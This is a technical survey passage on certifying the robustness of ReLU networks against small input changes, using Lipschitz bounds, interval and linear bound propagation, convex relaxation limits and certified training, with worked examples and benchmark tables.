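The choice of norm also affects the bound. In ℓ2, each of these layers preserves length, so every factor is 1 and the product is exact. An evaluator who wants an ℓ∞ radius can take the ℓ2 bound and convert it once at the end. However many layers there are, this loosens the bound by a factor of at most the square root of the number of inputs, which is √2 for this network and 28 for an MNIST image.

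Even in ℓ2, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants can overestimate the constant of the whole network. For example, one layer might double the first value and halve the second, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

In wide random ReLU networks, the product bound grows much faster with depth than the true Lipschitz constant. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) studied untrained networks with a common kind of random initial weights in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*. They proved that for wide networks without biases, the true constant grows with the number of hidden layers H only as √ln(eH), up to a fixed factor. This expression is 1 for one hidden layer and about 2 for 21. A wide square layer with these weights has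 a spectral norm near 2.8, so adding 20 such layers multiplies the product bound by about a billion.

The theorem requires the width to be at least the number of inputs times the sixth power of the depth, again up to constants and a logarithm, and no practical deep network is that wide. For networks with biases, Dirksen and colleagues could prove only that the growth lies between the same slow rate and roughly the square root of the depth. The theorem also doesn't cover trained networks. But it does show that a network can have a product bound in the billions even when its sensitivity has barely increased.

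The bound grows more slowly with depth in residual networks, whose blocks add their input to their output. The Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, so a block that computes x + h(x) has a bound of 1 plus the constant of h. Fifty blocks in which h has a constant of 0.1 give a bound of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

Computing the exact constant would avoid this slack, but Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that the problem is NP-hard. Ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, note that this holds even for shallow ReLU networks. The gradient changes whenever a neuron switches on or off, so finding the largest gradient, like finding the exact distance, means searching through the combinations of on and off neurons that occur. The size of the gradient at any single point is a lower bound on L.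 Sampling many points, as CLEVER does, gives a better estimate but can miss the steepest point.

### LipSDP

Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP in 2019 to get a tighter upper bound on the ℓ2 constant without going through the combinations. They compare two arbitrary inputs to the network. Write Δv for the difference in what a neuron receives and Δz for the difference in what it puts out. A ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input and never by more, so Δz lies between 0 and Δv. In one inequality,

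Δz · (Δv − Δz) ≥ 0.

This is the slope constraint. It holds whether the neuron is on for both inputs, off for both, or on for only one. The product bound uses only the weaker fact that Δz is no larger than Δv in size.

To turn these constraints into a bound, LipSDP assigns each neuron j a multiplier λⱼ that is zero or positive, and looks for the smallest L for which

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² − Σ λⱼ Δzⱼ(Δvⱼ − Δzⱼ)

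is never negative, whatever values Δx and the Δzⱼ take. The terms in the sum are never negative for a real network. If the whole expression is never negative either, then ‖Δf‖ can never exceed L‖Δx‖, which makes L a valid bound.

On the two-neuron network one can do this by hand, with the margin as the output. Take L = 2 and a multiplier of 4 for both neurons. The expression then equals

2(Δv₁ − Δz₁)² + 2(Δv₂ − Δz₂)² + (Δz₁ − Δz₂)²,

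which is a sum of squares and so cannot be negative. The certified ℓ2 radius is therefore 1.5/2 = 0.75, the exact distance.

For larger networks, a computer has to find the multipliers. The expression is quadratic, so its coefficients form a symmetric matrix, and the expression is never negative exactly when that matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Minimising L² under this condition is a semidefinite programme, a standard optimisation problem that solvers can handle reliably when the matrix is small.

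LipSDP has a more accurate form with one multiplier per neuron and a form with one per layer that needs less computation. For the pair of layers that double and halve, with ReLUs between them, LipSDP gives the true constant of 1 when the neurons have separate multipliers of 1/2 and 8. The best bound with one shared multiplier is 2.125, because the two neurons need very different values, but this is still tighter than the product bound of 4. The original paper also allowed multipliers that link pairs of neurons, but ul Abdeen and colleagues avoid that version because later researchers found counterexamples to it.

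When the programme bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores rather than of one margin, the certified radius becomes g(x₀)/(√2·L). The √2 appears because a margin is the difference between two scores, so its ℓ2 constant can be up to √2 times that of the list. Running the programme on each margin separately avoids this factor but takes one run per rival class.

The matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, so a network of 60 layers with 100 neurons in each hidden layer needs about 5,900 rows. Researchers disagree about how the amount of computation grows. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, say it grows exponentially with depth, whereas Dirksen and colleagues say LipSDP runs in polynomial time. Ul Abdeen and colleagues say that a closely related programme scales with the cube of the number of neurons.

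Xu and Sivaranjani's published timings fit cubic growth better. With 60 neurons per layer, the per-neuron version took 28 seconds for 10 layers and 211 seconds for 20. Doubling the depth multiplied the time by 7.6, close to the factor of 8 expected from cubic growth. Even with cubic growth, the method is too slow for large networks, since ten times as many neurons take about a thousand times as long.

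### Splitting the programme by layer

Most of the LipSDP matrix is zero, because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. Xu and Sivaranjani used this in 2024 to build ECLipsE, which replaces the large condition by a chain of small ones. For ReLU networks the chain starts from the identity matrix, M₀ = I, and continues with

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ Λᵢ Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ Λᵢ,

where Λᵢ holds the multipliers of layer i on its diagonal. If every Mᵢ has only positive eigenvalues, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_N M_{N−1}⁻¹ W_Nᵀ is a valid Lipschitz bound. Each step involves matrices no larger than one or two layers, so the total work grows in proportion to depth.

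The two-neuron network needs a single step. W₁W₁ᵀ is twice the identity, so with both multipliers equal to λ, M₁ is (λ − λ²/2) times the identity. The best choice is λ = 1, which gives M₁ = ½I. The output weights are (1, 1), the last formula gives L² = 4, and L is 2 as before. (The multiplier is 1 here and 4 in the earlier calculation because this version divides everything by L².)

For a fixed set of multipliers, the split does not loosen the bound. Any looseness relative to LipSDP comes from how ECLipsE chooses the multipliers. LipSDP adjusts the multipliers of all layers together, while ECLipsE sets those of layer i using the weights of layer i + 1 and never revises them, so a choice that suits the next layer may be a poor one for layers much deeper in the network.

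Passing the matrix Mᵢ forward makes the split worthwhile. Ul Abdeen and colleagues prove that if one cuts the programme into completely independent problems, one per layer, the best answer for each is the square of that layer's spectral norm, which gives the product bound again.

ECLipsE-Fast uses one multiplier per layer and computes the multiplier's best value from a formula, so it needs no solver. Its result is never worse than the product bound. With the formula's multiplier, the largest eigenvalue of Mᵢ⁻¹ is at most ‖Wᵢ‖² times that of Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹, and multiplying these factors across the layers gives the square of the product bound.

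ECLipsE-Gen-Local, the 2025 extension, also uses information about the input region. At each layer, the diagonal of Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ holds the squared Lipschitz bound of each neuron's input. The program multiplies the Lipschitz bound by the region's radius to get the input's range around its value at the centre. A ReLU's slope is exactly 1 if this range stays above zero and exactly 0 if it stays below. Narrower slope ranges give a tighter bound for the next layer.

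When every neuron in a layer has a fixed slope, the program multiplies that layer's weights into the next layer's before taking any norm. This removes all the error in the 20-layer example because the product of its weight matrices is the identity.

Xu and Sivaranjani give three versions of the local method. Acc solves a small semidefinite programme for each layer with one multiplier per neuron, Fast does the same with one multiplier per layer, and CF uses a closed-form expression.

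### Tests on networks of 30 to 70 layers

Xu and Sivaranjani first compared the methods on small random ReLU networks with five inputs and two outputs. With 40 neurons per layer, ECLipsE's bound was 1.3 times that of per-neuron LipSDP at 5 layers and 4.2 times at 25. For ECLipsE-Fast, the ratio rose from 2.3 to 36. Choosing multipliers one layer at a time therefore loosens the bound more as depth increases. Both bounds still remained far below the product, which reached 24,404 at 25 layers, where LipSDP's bound was 2.1. On the deepest of these networks, ECLipsE took 29 seconds, LipSDP 98, and ECLipsE-Fast 0.04.

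For the deeper tests, they used random networks with 60 to 120 neurons per layer and ELU activations, a smooth variant of ReLU. Running LipSDP on a whole network was too slow, so they split each network into ten-layer pieces, ran LipSDP on each piece and multiplied the results. This is a weak baseline because the multiplication brings back some of the product bound's error.

A better bound is available for the narrowest networks. GLipSDP, which Pauli and colleagues published in 2024, matched per-neuron LipSDP to every printed digit on all 20 small networks, and it also finished on the deep networks with 60 neurons per layer.

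| Layers | Product bound | GLipSDP | ECLipsE | Local, Acc | Local, CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 51,000 | 0.58 | 3.2 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 29 |
| 40 | 310,000 | 0.078 | 0.73 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 21 |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 5.3 | 72 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 4,400 |
| 60 | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 3.4 | 100 | 55 | 14,500 |
| 70 | 7.4 × 10¹³ | 201 | 9,100 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.2 million |

ECLipsE's Lipschitz bound is about 6 times larger than GLipSDP's at 30 layers and 45 times larger at 70, which would shrink a certified radius by the same factor. But ECLipsE ran in one to four minutes, compared with two to eleven for GLipSDP, and it also finished on wider networks. GLipSDP needed more than an hour once layers had 80 neurons. With 100 neurons per layer, Acc took 5 to 18 minutes on a laptop, Fast took 1 to 5 minutes, and CF took less than 3 seconds.

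The local results hold within an ℓ2 distance of 1 from one chosen input. Acc's local bounds were below 0.01, often far below, on 12 of the 20 deep networks, and ran from 55 to 37,000 on the other eight. On five of those eight, even the cut-up LipSDP was tighter, although it bounds the constant over all inputs. In the 60-layer row of the table, GLipSDP's global bound is 16 times tighter than the local one.

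Xu and Sivaranjani highlight networks where Acc's bound was more than ten million times tighter than LipSDP's. Those results compare a local constant with a global one, so they show that the network is nearly flat around one input but provide little evidence of how well either method estimates its own constant.

The local method's bound can change abruptly with the radius. On a random 60-layer network with leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope below zero, Acc's bound was 9.3 × 10¹¹ at a radius of 1/5 and 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ at 1/25. At 1/625 it matched the gradient at the centre, 6.3 × 10⁻⁶, so no valid bound could have been lower.

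The method's steps account for a jump of this size. Narrow ranges fix more slopes, which tightens the Lipschitz bounds for the next layer and so narrows its ranges too. Wide ranges likewise widen the ranges of the next layer. CF showed no such jump on this network, and even at a radius of 1/3,125 its bound was 5.7 × 10¹³.

### Trained networks and control systems

These deep networks were untrained, with random weights scaled so that each layer's spectral norm lay in a chosen range. A network whose output changes by a ten-billionth of the change in its input would be useless as a classifier. The only trained networks in the study classify MNIST digits and have three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future work.

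They trained one of the MNIST networks in the ordinary way and the other with a penalty on large gradients. The second had smaller local Lipschitz bounds, and PGD changed its classifications less often at every radius from 1/256 to 1/2. The bounds and the attack results agree, as one would hope, but this is evidence from only one pair of networks. On the penalised network, the local bounds gave a mean certified radius 6.14 times larger than the product bound did.

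Much of the benefit of local bounds on the ordinary network appears at radii too small to be useful. The network's Lipschitz bound was about 78.7 at radius 1/2, wherever the region was centred. It fell to roughly 70 to 74 at radius 1/16, and to between 15 and 21 at radius 1/256, which is equivalent to changing a single pixel by about one grey level. For an input with a margin of 10, the bound at radius 1/2 certifies robustness up to a radius of 10/(√2 × 78.7), or about 0.09. The same formula would give a larger radius with the bound at 1/256, but that bound is valid only up to 1/256, so it certifies robustness only up to about 0.004.

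Researchers in control theory have taken the idea of splitting further. In their setting, a network repeatedly adjusts a physical system based on its measured state, and they ask whether small disturbances die out. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of proof. One keeps every neuron in a single large semidefinite programme. The other replaces the whole network with its Lipschitz constant, which is fast but discards information about how the network and the physical system interact.

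Their method combines layer-by-layer Lipschitz estimation with a condition whose size depends only on the widths of the last two layers, so adding layers doesn't enlarge it. They report the best bounds so far for large systems of this type. The result concerns how disturbances grow over time and doesn't give a certified radius for a classifier.

### Networks built to have a small constant

Developers can also avoid the problem by designing a network so that the product bound is small. If every weight matrix preserves length, each spectral norm is 1 and the ℓ2 product bound is 1 at any depth. The certified radius is then the smallest margin divided by √2, and computing it takes one run of the network and one division.

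Ordinary training steps would destroy this property, so developers need a way to keep the matrices orthogonal, meaning length-preserving. Luo and colleagues describe several. The Cayley transform starts from any matrix B whose transpose is −B and computes

(I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹,

which is always orthogonal. Training adjusts B freely and the weights follow. For two inputs, B = [[0, −2], [2, 0]] gives a rotation by 90 degrees. A rotation by 180 degrees would need infinite entries, since the transform cannot produce a matrix with an eigenvalue of −1. For the same reason it cannot produce the layer of the 20-layer example.

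Björck's method instead repeatedly corrects an existing matrix. In its simplest form, each step replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), which pushes every stretching factor of the matrix towards 1. A factor of 1.2 becomes 0.936 after one step, 0.994 after two and 0.9999 after three.

A less strict approach leaves the weights unconstrained and adds the Lipschitz bound to the training loss. The product bound is easy to use but loose. LipSDP would give a tighter bound, but during training both the weights and the multipliers vary, so the problem is no longer a semidefinite programme. Ul Abdeen and colleagues rewrite the network in new variables that make the condition solvable again, and alternate between improving accuracy and tightening the bound. The computation still grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so they also propose a version that requires less computation by imposing a separate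 condition on each layer and checking it only on randomly chosen low-dimensional subspaces.

They report competitive accuracy and better Lipschitz bounds on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But an inequality that holds on a subspace can fail outside it, so certifying the finished network still requires computing a bound in full.

A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee a large radius, because scaling down the scores shrinks both the constant and the margins. Orthogonal layers keep the constant at or below 1, so training has to produce large margins within that limit. Each inactive ReLU also removes part of the difference between two inputs, so the true constant of a deep network may be well below 1. If it is, the radius calculated from the bound of 1 understates the network's robustness.

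## Computing a lower bound by passing ranges through the layers

A Lipschitz bound assumes the margin may fall at its steepest rate all the way from the original input. For the two-neuron network at (−1, 0), the bound certified a radius of only 0.25, a third of the true distance. Another family of methods fixes a radius and works out, layer by layer, which values each neuron can take for inputs within that radius. If, for every rival class, the resulting range for the margin lies above zero, no adversarial example exists within the radius. Repeating the test at different radii gives a certified radius.

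### Interval bound propagation

The simplest of these methods keeps one range per neuron and nothing else. Gowal and colleagues and Mirman and colleagues both published versions of it in 2018. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, write each range as a centre c and a half-width δ. A layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

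c′ = Wc + b, δ′ = |W|δ,

where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. The ReLU then acts on the two ends of each range separately, so a range from −1 to 3 becomes 0 to 3.

For the two-neuron network at (1, 0) and radius 0.4, x1 lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and x2 between −0.4 and 0.4. Each neuron receives a value between 0.2 and 1.8, and the ReLU leaves that range unchanged. Adding the two outputs and subtracting 0.5 gives a margin between −0.1 and 3.1, so the test fails, although the margin never actually drops below 0.7. At a general radius ε up to 0.5, the lower end of the margin is

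2(1 − 2ε) − 0.5 = 1.5 − 4ε,

which certifies 0.375, half the exact distance of 0.75.

Intervals lose the other half because they don't account for both neurons depending on the same x2. The product of the layers' ℓ∞ norms also gave 0.375 at this input, for the same reason.

Intervals never give a smaller ℓ∞ radius than that product does, because they use each neuron's own weights instead of the largest row sum in the layer. They can give a much larger radius, since a ReLU that stays off contributes nothing. At (−1, 0), intervals certify a radius of 0.625.

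Interval propagation takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, so it is feasible at any depth. But in the 20-layer network of the previous section, the final ranges are 1,024 times too wide, the same factor as for the product of the norms.

### Enclosing a ReLU between two lines

A program can keep track of what neurons have in common by bounding each neuron with linear functions instead of two numbers. A stable ReLU is linear over its range, but an unstable one has a kink at zero, so the program encloses it between two straight lines.

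Suppose the neuron receives a value y between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of that range:

max(0, y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

The line matches the ReLU at both ends of the range and is furthest from it at y = 0, where the error is −lu/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 3, the line is 0.75(y + 1). At y = 0 it allows an output of 0.75, but the neuron outputs 0. If l and u both double, the largest error doubles too.

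The lower line can be αy for any α between 0 and 1. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin, which gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, so α is 0.75 in this example. CROWN, published later that year by Zhang and colleagues, chooses the slope separately for each neuron. It sets α to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. A related method, CNN-Cert, extends the approach to convolutional networks with pooling layers and residual blocks.

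### Working backwards to the input

The program combines the lines by substitution, starting from the margin:

1. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. It replaces each output by its lower line if the weight is positive and by its upper line if the weight is negative.
3. Each line is a linear function of what that neuron receives, which is in turn a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The program substitutes this sum and collects the terms.
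4. It repeats the last two steps until only the input values remain.

The result is a single linear lower bound on the margin, g(x) ≥ a·x + d. The smallest value of this bound within an ℓ∞ radius ε of x₀ is a·x₀ + d − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a's entries. For an ℓ2 radius, the formula uses the Euclidean length ‖a‖₂ instead of ‖a‖₁.

Collecting terms lets opposite effects cancel before the program assumes the worst about the input. At (1, 0) and radius 0.75, each neuron in the two-neuron network receives a value between −0.5 and 2.5. CROWN therefore uses α = 1, and the two outputs are at least x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Their sum is 2·x1, so

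g(x) ≥ 2·x1 − 0.5 ≥ 1.5 − 2ε,

which certifies the exact distance of 0.75. This is the inequality from the proof by hand, found by a procedure that works for any ReLU network.

Fast-Lin does slightly worse here. Its lower slope at radius ε is (1 + 2ε)/(4ε), which falls below 1 once the neurons become unstable at ε = 0.5. The bound stays positive only up to a radius of 1/√2, or about 0.707.

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can also search for the best slopes by gradient ascent and stop at any step. The verifier α,β-CROWN does this. It took first place in the 2026 competition using linear bounds together with branch and bound, which splits a problem into easier cases, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

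Drawing the lines requires the range [l, u] of every unstable neuron, so the program has to run the same substitution for each neuron, one layer at a time. A neuron in layer 20 needs a pass back through 19 layers. The total work therefore grows with the square of the depth, as Salman and colleagues point out, while the work for intervals grows in proportion to the depth.

### How errors build up with depth

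Linear bounds lose nothing at stable neurons, so they are exact for the 20-layer network near its input. Depth hurts through the unstable neurons.

Adding a second layer to the two-neuron network shows the effect. At (−1, 0) and radius 0.7, each of the two neurons receives a value between −2.4 and 0.4. They are never on together, because x1 is negative throughout the region, so their outputs sum to at most 0.4. The upper lines, drawn for each neuron separately, allow a sum of up to 0.6. Suppose a neuron in the second layer receives this sum minus 0.5. It is off for every input in the region, because it never receives more than −0.1. The linear bounds put its upper limit at 0.1, so the program has to treat it as unstable and give it an upper line too, which adds more error. Intervals would put the upper limit at 0.3.

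These errors carry into the third layer, where the wider ranges increase the largest error of each unstable neuron. Salman and colleagues warn that this recursion can be a particular problem for very deep networks and for recurrent ones, which apply the same layer many times.

### What Fast-Lin achieved

When Fast-Lin appeared in 2018, exact verifiers could take hours on a network of 300 neurons. Weng and colleagues computed bounds for networks with up to seven layers and more than ten thousand neurons in about a minute per image on a single processor core. They averaged the certified ℓ∞ radius over 100 test images, with a randomly chosen wrong class for each, and compared it with the distance at which Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded.

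| Dataset and network | Certified radius | Attack distance | Ratio | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.129 | 4.2 | 0.16 s |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.148 | 6.7 | 1.1 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.130 | 16 | 2.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.024 | 14 | 26 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.0009 | 0.019 | 21 | 37 s |
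| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.022 | 16 | 11 s |

The dataset and the width change along with the depth, so only the three MNIST rows allow a fair comparison of depths. From two to four layers, the certified radius shrinks by a factor of almost four, while the attack distance barely changes. Most of the growing gap between them probably comes from looseness in the bound. On two MNIST networks with only 20 neurons per layer, an exact verifier found mean distances of 0.078 and 0.068. The attack overestimated these by 4% and 19%, while Fast-Lin underestimated them by factors of 2.5 and 3.

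Even so, Fast-Lin certified much larger radii than the product of the layers' norms, which gave about 0.00001 on the four-layer MNIST network. Weng and colleagues also used the neurons' ranges to bound the local Lipschitz constant, in a variant called Fast-Lip. For ℓ∞ changes, Fast-Lip's radii were smaller than Fast-Lin's on every network in the comparison, and about 17 times smaller on the seven-layer one. Its radii were larger than Fast-Lin's on some shallow networks for changes measured by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes.

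Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a bound within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the minimum ℓ1 distortion on every network, where n is the number of neurons. For ten thousand neurons, that factor is about 9. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how tight the bounds can be on typical networks.

### The convex relaxation barrier

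Many similar methods appeared around the same time. DeepZ and DeepPoly came from research on program analysis, and Wong and Kolter derived a bound from the theory of linear programming. Their layer-by-layer calculation turned out to be the same as Fast-Lin's. This raised the question of how much researchers could tighten the bound by improving the lines.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman and colleagues found the tightest bound that any method can give if it relaxes each neuron separately. Such a method replaces the graph of each ReLU with a convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains it. For an input between l and u, the smallest convex region is a triangle whose sides are the upper line, the line z = 0 and the line z = y, where z is the neuron's output. Fast-Lin and CROWN use only one of the two lower sides, or a line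 between them. A linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, can use all three sides for all neurons at once, and its result is at least as tight as that of any such method. Salman and colleagues also proved that the bounds derived from linear-programming theory cannot exceed this limit.

The limit does not apply to methods that relax several neurons jointly, to certain semidefinite programmes, to bounds from local Lipschitz constants, or to exact verifiers.

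The barrier affects even the two-neuron network. At (−1, 0), proving that the answer stays B requires upper limits on the neurons' outputs, and the triangle has only one upper side. Using that side gives a certified radius of 2/3, which is better than the 0.625 from intervals, but no choice of lower slopes can raise it to the true radius of 0.75.

To measure the barrier on trained networks, Salman and colleagues solved two linear programs for every neuron to get the tightest ranges, then one more for each rival class. They ran these on a cluster with 1,000 processor nodes, using more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST, trained in three ways. The exact solver had a limit of one hour per problem, and the attack was PGD.

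| Training and ℓ∞ radius | Certified, fast linear bounds | Certified, best relaxation | Certified, exact solver | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% | 79.63% |
| On adversarial examples, 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 84.14% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound, 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 86.61% |

For the network trained on adversarial examples, the best relaxation certified about 10 percentage points more of the images as robust than the fast bounds did. The exact solver added at least another 27 points. Much of the gap remaining after the relaxation therefore comes from the relaxation itself, not only from weak attacks, even though the network has just two hidden layers.

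The gap nearly disappears in the last row, where the developers had trained the network using the bound itself. Salman and colleagues conclude that the barrier matters less when one can choose the network. It remains a firm limit on this kind of proof for anyone measuring an existing network.

### Relaxing several neurons together

Theorists have studied two possible ways around the barrier. One is to compute the same function with a different network that suits the relaxation, and the other is to relax several neurons jointly.

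Rewriting a network can, in principle, tighten its interval bounds. Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that any continuous function can be approximated as closely as one likes by a ReLU network that intervals can certify. But in 2022, Mirman and colleagues found that intervals cannot precisely handle functions with points of non-invertibility, which are roughly places where the function turns back on itself.

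For the triangle relaxation, Baader and colleagues showed in 2024 that rewriting fails even for a very simple function, the larger of two numbers. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, take the network

max(x1, x2) = x2 + max(0, x1 − x2),

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The ReLU receives a value between −1 and 1, so its upper line is 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.5. Adding x2 gives 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5, which can reach 1.5, although the larger of the two inputs never exceeds 1. By Baader and colleagues' theorem, any other ReLU network for this function would also have an inexact bound.

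A relaxation that covers more than one neuron solves the problem. Since x1 is at most 1, the ReLU's output is at most 1 − x2. A triangle around the ReLU alone cannot express this constraint because it involves x2, which another neuron passes on unchanged. With the constraint, the upper bound on the sum is 1, its true maximum. The first published multi-neuron method, k-ReLU, would not include this constraint because it combines only unstable neurons, and the network has just one.

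In the two-neuron network, at most one neuron is on when x1 is negative. A joint relaxation can use this to certify the exact value of 0.75 at (−1, 0).

Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that a convex relaxation can fail to give the exact answer even if it treats all neurons of a layer jointly and as tightly as possible. In their example, the first layer of a network has two outputs, u1 and u2. It can produce the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2), among others, but never (1, 1). Any convex region that contains the first two pairs must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair the first layer can produce but 0 at (1, 1). The relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of 0 when the true minimum is 1. Multiplying the final weights by a thousand makes the error a thousand times larger.

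This failure requires at least two hidden layers, because the impossible pair loosens the bound only when another nonlinear layer acts on it. With a single hidden layer, the quantity to bound is a weighted sum of the layer's outputs, and the minimum of that sum over the smallest convex region containing the true outputs equals its minimum over the true outputs.

Relaxing several layers at once does not always remove the error, even if each step covers a fixed fraction of the layers, say 90%. Mao, Zhang and Vechev show this by separating the two halves of the example with layers that merely copy their input, adding more until no single step covers both halves. Only a relaxation of the entire network in one step is always exact, and that is as hard to compute as the original problem. The three researchers used a tool described in a 2026 manuscript to formalise all their proofs in Lean, a language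 that lets a computer check every step.

Any ReLU network can be rewritten, without changing its function on the chosen inputs, so that the best layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation gives exact bounds. The triangle relaxation lacks this advantage. The proof adds neurons that clip the output to its true range, so building them requires already knowing the exact bounds. The proof therefore shows that suitable networks exist but gives no practical way to find them.

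### Training a network to suit the bounds

Certified training looks for such networks by gradient descent. For each training image, it propagates ranges from the image at a chosen radius, takes the worst margin those ranges allow for each rival class, and lowers the loss at those margins, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss on the image itself. The calculation consists of sums, products and absolute values, so software can compute its gradient with respect to the weights in the usual way.

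For the two-neuron network at (1, 0), the cross-entropy is 0.20 at the input and 0.40 at the worst point within radius 0.4, where the margin is 0.7. Intervals give a lower bound of −0.1 on the margin, which corresponds to an upper bound of 0.74 on the loss. Training on this upper bound can lower it by making the network more robust or by making the intervals tighter.

Networks trained with interval bounds have consistently reached higher certified accuracy than those trained with tighter relaxations, which is the opposite of what one might expect. In 2022, Jovanović and colleagues attributed this to the training problem becoming harder to optimise as the bounds become tighter.

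Mao, Müller and colleagues define a network's tightness as the width of its true output range divided by the width of the range computed with intervals. They measure it for very small changes to the input. In a check against an exact solver on a small MNIST network, this local value differed from the true tightness by at most 0.5% at radii up to 0.05 and by 2.2% at 0.1.

Near (1, 0), the two-neuron network has a tightness of 0.5, because the margin changes by up to 2ε while the intervals allow 4ε. For two layers without ReLUs, intervals are exact if and only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, where a path's sign is the sign of the product of its weights. Both paths from x1 to the margin are positive, but the two paths from x2 have opposite signs, which is why the intervals allow twice the actual change.

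Requiring exact intervals severely restricts a network. A two-layer linear network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights has 100 input-output pairs, and in each pair the input has a positive or negative overall effect on the output. If the intervals are exact, only 19 of those signs can be chosen freely. A network under such constraints can fit fewer functions, and its ordinary accuracy suffers.

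Mao, Müller and colleagues compared training methods for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training and COLT do not use intervals. IBP-R adds them as a mild penalty, SABR propagates only a small part of the permitted region, and IBP propagates all of it. The certified accuracies come from verifiers more precise than intervals, and the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

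| Training method | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | not given |
| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | not given |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
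| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

At both radii, ordinary accuracy falls as tightness rises. Full interval training (IBP) is 18 points less accurate than adversarial training at 2/255 and 27 points less accurate at 8/255. Despite this loss, IBP certifies almost 11 points less than IBP-R at 2/255. At 8/255, the two methods with the tightest intervals certify the most.

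SABR propagates a region too small to prove anything about the full radius, so its training loss is not a valid bound on the worst-case loss. The certified accuracy is still valid, because a separate verifier checks the trained network.

Adversarial training also makes networks easier to certify, although it does not target the bounds. Weng and colleagues found that it raised Fast-Lin's average certified radius on a four-layer MNIST network from 0.008 to 0.112. The rise may reflect greater robustness, tighter bounds or both.

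### Depth and width

Tightness also depends on a network's shape. For linear networks with random Gaussian weights, Mao, Müller and colleagues proved that a hidden layer of width d between two weight matrices reduces the expected tightness to about √(π/2d). At a width of 500, that is 0.056. For L weight matrices, the tightness is at most this value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. With ten weight matrices and hidden layers of width 500, it is at most 0.056⁵, so the intervals are at least about 1.8 million times too wide.

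Doubling the width therefore lowers the bound on tightness by a factor of about 1.4 for each hidden layer, while doubling the depth squares the bound. Rescaling the random weights doesn't change the tightness, because it stretches the true range and the intervals equally. In measurements on untrained ReLU networks, tightness also declined polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

Certified training has to overcome this initial looseness, which is greater in deeper networks. When Mao, Müller and colleagues trained convolutional networks of 3 to 13 layers with intervals at a radius of 2/255, the share of CIFAR-10 training images that intervals could certify peaked at seven layers and then fell. A deeper network can normally fit its training images at least as well as a shallower one, so the fall suggests that the need to keep the intervals tight limited how well the deeper networks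 could fit. Tightness fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose, which fits this explanation, since the deepest networks lost more flexibility in keeping the intervals usable.

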